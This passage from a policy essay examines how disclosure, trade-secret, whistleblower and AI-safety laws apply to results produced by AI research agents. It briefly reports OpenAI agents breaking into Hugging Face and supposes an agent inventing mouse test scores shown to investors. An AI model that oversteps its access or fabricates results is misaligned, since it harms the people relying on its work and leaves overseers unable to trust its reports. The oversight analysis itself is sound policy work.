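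Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible, because evaluators have limited time and must negotiate redactions to protect intellectual property. Even an investigation that Cotra holds up as a good example left material out. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thought that a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as the investigators could, which is not true of the Anthropic assessment.

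### An evaluator inside the K-17 company

Suppose the K-17 company let in a team the size of METR's, including a toxicologist and a statistician, for the same eleven weeks. How much could the team find out?

The auditors could quickly check for fabrication by comparing the run record with the contract laboratory's records. The toxicologist could also look through the fifty-nine discarded compounds for a poison. They would have more trouble deciding whether K-17 works, because that would take a new experiment that someone would have to pay for.

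Evaluators could not read all the records. METR's team of two and a half people, working 40 hours a week for eleven weeks, would have 1,100 hours. Anthropic's search for CRISPR-like repeats used 950 agents for 21 hours, or nearly 20,000 agent-hours. Even if the team had worked only on that project's records, it would have had a little over three minutes for each agent-hour. Evaluators would have to either sample the records, which makes it easy to miss a single invented entry, or use AI to read them, ideally a model from a different company.

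The evaluators would be better placed to publish their findings than METR was. They could report that the laboratory had confirmed the experiment took place. That statement reveals nothing to competitors and leaves little room for interpretation, so the company would have no commercial reason to redact it. Whether Anthropic's research is accelerating dangerously, however, is a judgement based on ambiguous secret data, and a second reader of that data could reasonably disagree.

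Embedded evaluators are a better substitute for public scrutiny when the question is narrow and factual. In Tristan Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI over Navier–Stokes, for example, an evaluator with access to the company's records could have said when OpenAI sent the first prompt and whether the model had trained on Buckmaster's drafts. A rival could not have learned how the model works from either answer.

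## What can the law force companies to disclose?

The new AI laws force companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks from their models, but hardly anything about the scientific results those models produce. Legislatures could demand more, but in the United States the government may have to compensate a company for publishing its secrets. That depends largely on who receives the information and what confidentiality the law guaranteed when the company submitted it.

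### California's SB 53

California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

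The act defines "catastrophic" narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

Evidence that K-17, the imaginary kidney drug, damages the heart does not come close to meeting this definition. The poison among the discarded compounds comes closer, because a model that designs poisons could help somebody make a chemical weapon. But developers have to report only "critical safety incidents", and a poison that nobody has used isn't one. The company behind K-17 is also probably not a frontier developer. Isomorphic's IsoDDE seems to fall outside the act too, because it predicts how molecules interact and is not designed for general use.

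SB 53 almost certainly covers Anthropic and OpenAI. But discovering a weakness in encryption is not a cyberattack, so nothing in the law clearly required them to report the cryptographic findings they took to the government in 2026.

A developer may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Nobody has to approve the redactions first. These rules cover only documents that the act requires, so they didn't apply to METR's voluntary assessment of Anthropic.

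### New York and the European Union

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk, so it wouldn't cover K-17 either. Reports required by the act go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that this office can write further rules, which could include new reporting or publication requirements. Large developers must register by January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state set up an enforcement team in November.

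Illinois has also passed a frontier-AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Several states are collecting confidential reports, so one regulator could easily miss what another knows. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states share the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

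The EU's AI Act exempts models that companies develop and use solely for scientific research, along with their output. A system built only to find drugs would therefore be exempt. The Act covers general-purpose models on the European market, and developers of the most powerful ones must assess "systemic" risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission can also demand documents and test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so.

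A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to describe how a model has been used, including to develop other models. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what developers should disclose about internal use. A company could mention "scientific research" without naming any findings.

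Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only information they strictly need. It restricts what officials may pass on, but doesn't give companies a general right to withhold secrets from officials.

The Act also makes developers publish a summary of their training data, and the official template includes a question about whether they trained on users' conversations. This is relevant to Tristan Buckmaster's question about his Navier–Stokes drafts. But a "yes" wouldn't show whether his drafts were in the data, and the system that solved the problem was unreleased.

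| | SB 53 | RAISE | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| What the public gets | Risk plan and summaries, with redactions | Risk plan and summaries, with redactions | Training-data summary; risk summaries where needed, without sensitive commercial information |
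| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Must a company report an ordinary scientific result? | No | No | No |

### When publishing a secret means paying for it

The main US case on forced disclosure concerned pesticides. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it gave the EPA in order to sell its products. In 1978 Congress changed the law to let the agency disclose much of this data, and Monsanto sued.

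In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Whether disclosure would be a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data:

- Before October 1972, the law had not promised confidentiality, so Monsanto had no right to expect it.
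- Between 1972 and 1978, the law had promised to protect data that a company marked as a trade secret. Disclosing such data could be a taking.
- After the 1978 change, Monsanto knew that the agency might disclose its data and submitted it anyway, in return for permission to sell pesticides. Disclosure was not a taking.

Even for the data from 1972 to 1978, Monsanto could only ask for money. It could not stop the disclosure.

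Congress could therefore require the K-17 company to publish its animal data as a condition of selling the drug, provided it announced the rule first. Requiring disclosure is harder when a company doesn't need the government's permission to use a result. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette companies' ingredient lists public. The lead opinion held that letting companies sell a legal product was not a benefit the state could trade for their secrets.

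Requiring a company to show a secret to a regulator is much less of a problem, because the information stays secret. But a government that promises confidentiality may find it hard to publish the information later. If California decided to publish the quarterly summaries it had already collected under SB 53, developers could argue that the state owed them compensation.

AI companies have begun to use these arguments. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a separate law that makes developers publicly describe their training data, claiming among other things that the law took its trade secrets.

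### Asking for the regulator's files

Anyone can request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, when a company had been required to submit information, courts generally asked whether releasing it was likely to cause the company substantial competitive harm. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, requested records of how much money individual shops took in food stamps. It won under that test because the trial judge found that publication might do some competitive harm, but not substantial harm.

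The Supreme Court rejected the test by six votes to three in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Commercial information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary. The other three justices would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

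An agency could now withhold the results of a failed mouse experiment even if no competitor could profit from them. A 2016 amendment allows agencies to withhold records only if they foresee harm from releasing them, but courts have disagreed about how much this limits them. Congress can also remove the protection for particular kinds of information, as it largely did for safety studies of chemicals on the market. Requests to California and New York would be simpler but less successful, because both states exempt the AI incident and internal-risk reports entirely.

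### What insiders may reveal

Employees can sometimes disclose trade secrets that their company may lawfully withhold. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from federal and state trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in court papers filed under seal. If a scientist at the K-17 company found that an agent had invented the mouse scores shown to investors, the scientist could take the logs to securities regulators.

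The immunity doesn't cover giving the logs to a journalist or a university toxicologist, and it requires a suspected violation. If an AI developer's agents discovered that another firm's solvent was harming workers, an employee of the developer might have nothing illegal to report. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* proposes whistleblower protection as a counterweight to trade secrecy. It describes how Christopher Wylie risked liability for breaking confidentiality agreements when he spoke publicly about the harvesting of some 50 million Facebook profiles.

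European law allows more disclosure. The EU's trade-secrets directive excuses people who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest, even if they tell people other than officials. But a dangerous discovery isn't misconduct in itself, so this exception might not cover revealing the solvent either.

An employee also needs protection from dismissal, which trade-secret immunity doesn't provide. California's SB 53 gives some protection to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence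 that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

These provisions don't protect a chemist who finds heart damage in the K-17 data. The chemist would have to use California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected legal violations. RAISE has no whistleblower section, but New York's labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, even if nobody has broken a law.

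### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, the press reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. Some of the material may have gone to an outside AI-safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on October 9, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what they had disclosed.

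The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said that Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

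Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have asked Korbak to talk to METR and still objected to something he passed on. To judge, outsiders would need to see the messages and OpenAI's instructions, but these may contain the information OpenAI wants to protect.

If the messages to METR were the reason for the dismissal, whistleblower law probably offers little help. METR is a private nonprofit, so telling it something doesn't count as telling a government official or a lawyer, and SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the people employees may inform. A company can therefore invite evaluators in and still dismiss staff who tell them too much.

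Legislatures could fix this by adding approved auditors to the list. OpenAI could fairly object that it can't protect its secrets if every employee decides what an auditor should see, so the law could protect only relevant disclosures to auditors who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

### A duty to look for hazards and report them

Lawmakers could close the gap seen in the solvent case by extending the reporting duty in chemical law to anyone whose AI agents find credible evidence of harm. A company would then send the evidence to a regulator, which could warn the people at risk without publishing the method.

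A company could avoid having anything to report by not looking, so the duty would have to include a basic search, such as having a separate AI system screen the run record for toxicity and other known dangers. RAISE is a useful model for the deadline. Its reporting period can start when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the company can't delay the report by putting off a formal conclusion.

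The fines would also have to be much larger than those in the state laws. Suppose the K-17 company would gain $100 million by hiding the heart data and has a one-in-twenty chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $2 billion for the expected fine to outweigh the gain. Criminal liability for executives might work better, since a bankrupt company can't pay a fine.

### Legal protection in exchange for a deposit

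Another proposal would let a company sue over the theft of an AI-generated result only if it had already filed a confidential description with a regulator. US copyright law similarly requires owners of American works, in normal cases, to apply for registration and get a decision before they can sue. For K-17, the filing might cover the compound, the tests, the number of compounds tried and any known hazards.

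The proposal would have the least effect on the worst secrets, because a company with a fabricated result doesn't want to discuss it in court and would lose little by giving up the right to sue. It might also breach the World Trade Organization's intellectual-property agreement, which requires members to protect information that is secret, valuable and reasonably guarded, and doesn't mention registration.

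A government could avoid most of the treaty problem by keeping the existing right to sue and requiring a deposit only for the extra damages for malicious theft. To reach companies that never expect to sue, it could require deposits from anyone who wants public research money or time on government computers. *Monsanto* suggests that such a bargain would be constitutional if the terms were clear in advance.

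Somebody would still have to decide which deposits to examine. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose a method for AI systems that make decisions about people, such as job applicants. They argue that regulators should not accept claims of trade secrecy without checking them. Companies would disclose error rates, which reveal little to competitors. A suspicious pattern would create a presumption that the company should disclose more, which it could try to rebut. For research agents, the equivalent might be the share of positive findings that survived an independent repeat. If only 10 per cent did, the company would have to explain why its other records should stay secret.

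### Secrets that expire

A company could also place a result and its run record in escrow, where a trusted third party holds them and releases them after a fixed period. Patients could not wait five years to learn about heart damage, so some events, such as a serious injury or the company's bankruptcy, would have to trigger earlier release to a regulator.

SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted documents for five years, which is a weak form of escrow because the developer holds the only copy. Charnock and colleagues suggest a much shorter delay for disclosing some facts about internal AI models, first to auditors and regulators and soon afterwards to the public.

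A fixed expiry date works badly for some secrets. The recipe for a poison may be just as dangerous after ten years, and a manufacturing process may still be valuable. New York legislators have proposed a possible solution for business records held by the state. According to Reinvent Albany's *Group Memo of Support for A1410* (2026), companies can now get a blanket, indefinite exemption from public-records requests. The bill would require them to identify the parts that need protection and reapply periodically.

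For K-17, this would let the company renew protection for its manufacturing process while the mouse scores became public. A safety agency would have to decide whether information about the poison stays secret, since the company might no longer care about protecting it. Renewals could become a formality if officials had no time to read them, so protection should lapse unless someone approves the renewal.

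### Access for researchers

The law could give outside scientists a right to examine unpublished evidence. The EU already does something similar with social media. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. The regulator checks that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. A platform concerned about its trade secrets has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, and must suggest another way to provide the data. The researchers must publish their results free of charge.

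The equivalent for K-17 would be a statistician and a kidney specialist reading the mouse data and logs on a protected server. The company would worry about where they worked next, because the people best able to judge a kidney drug often advise other drug companies and can't forget a promising structure when their contract ends. Regulators could ban them from competing projects for a few years, and could hide the structure from anyone who needed only the scores. The ban would exclude some good experts, but the rest would see far more than they do now.

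Publication is the most important part of the European model. The university scientists who made Amgen sign confidentiality agreements could use them to keep its failed replications of their work hidden. A statute could make such agreements unenforceable against approved researchers who report that a result failed, while still protecting the recipe.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced AI models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

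The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of these proposals and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

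All three proposals concern the danger of models, so they wouldn't require anyone to show that K-17 works. A drug company that rented its AI system might never have to deal with the new regulator. Licensing releases would also do little about a model that a developer uses only internally, as OpenAI did with the one behind its 722 mathematics manuscripts.

The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would be inside the company while agents were working, and might notice a dangerous finding even though they had come to study the model. Unlike METR, they would not need an invitation, and their reports could go to an agency with power to act. Employees could also report suspected violations of law to them in confidence without facing a trade-secret claim, because the evaluators would be government officials.

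Supporters of binding rules argue that companies can too easily limit voluntary arrangements such as the White House Accord. In September, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations urged the Senate to make independent audits mandatory, because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". AI companies are also trying to influence the legislation. Hashim (2026) criticises a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. He calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now.

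Any of the three proposals could cover scientific results with a fairly small amendment. Congress could require developers to tell the new regulator, in confidence, about any hazardous findings their own AI agents make, including those about other companies' products. Congress would still need a separate law to cover drug companies and others that only rent AI systems.
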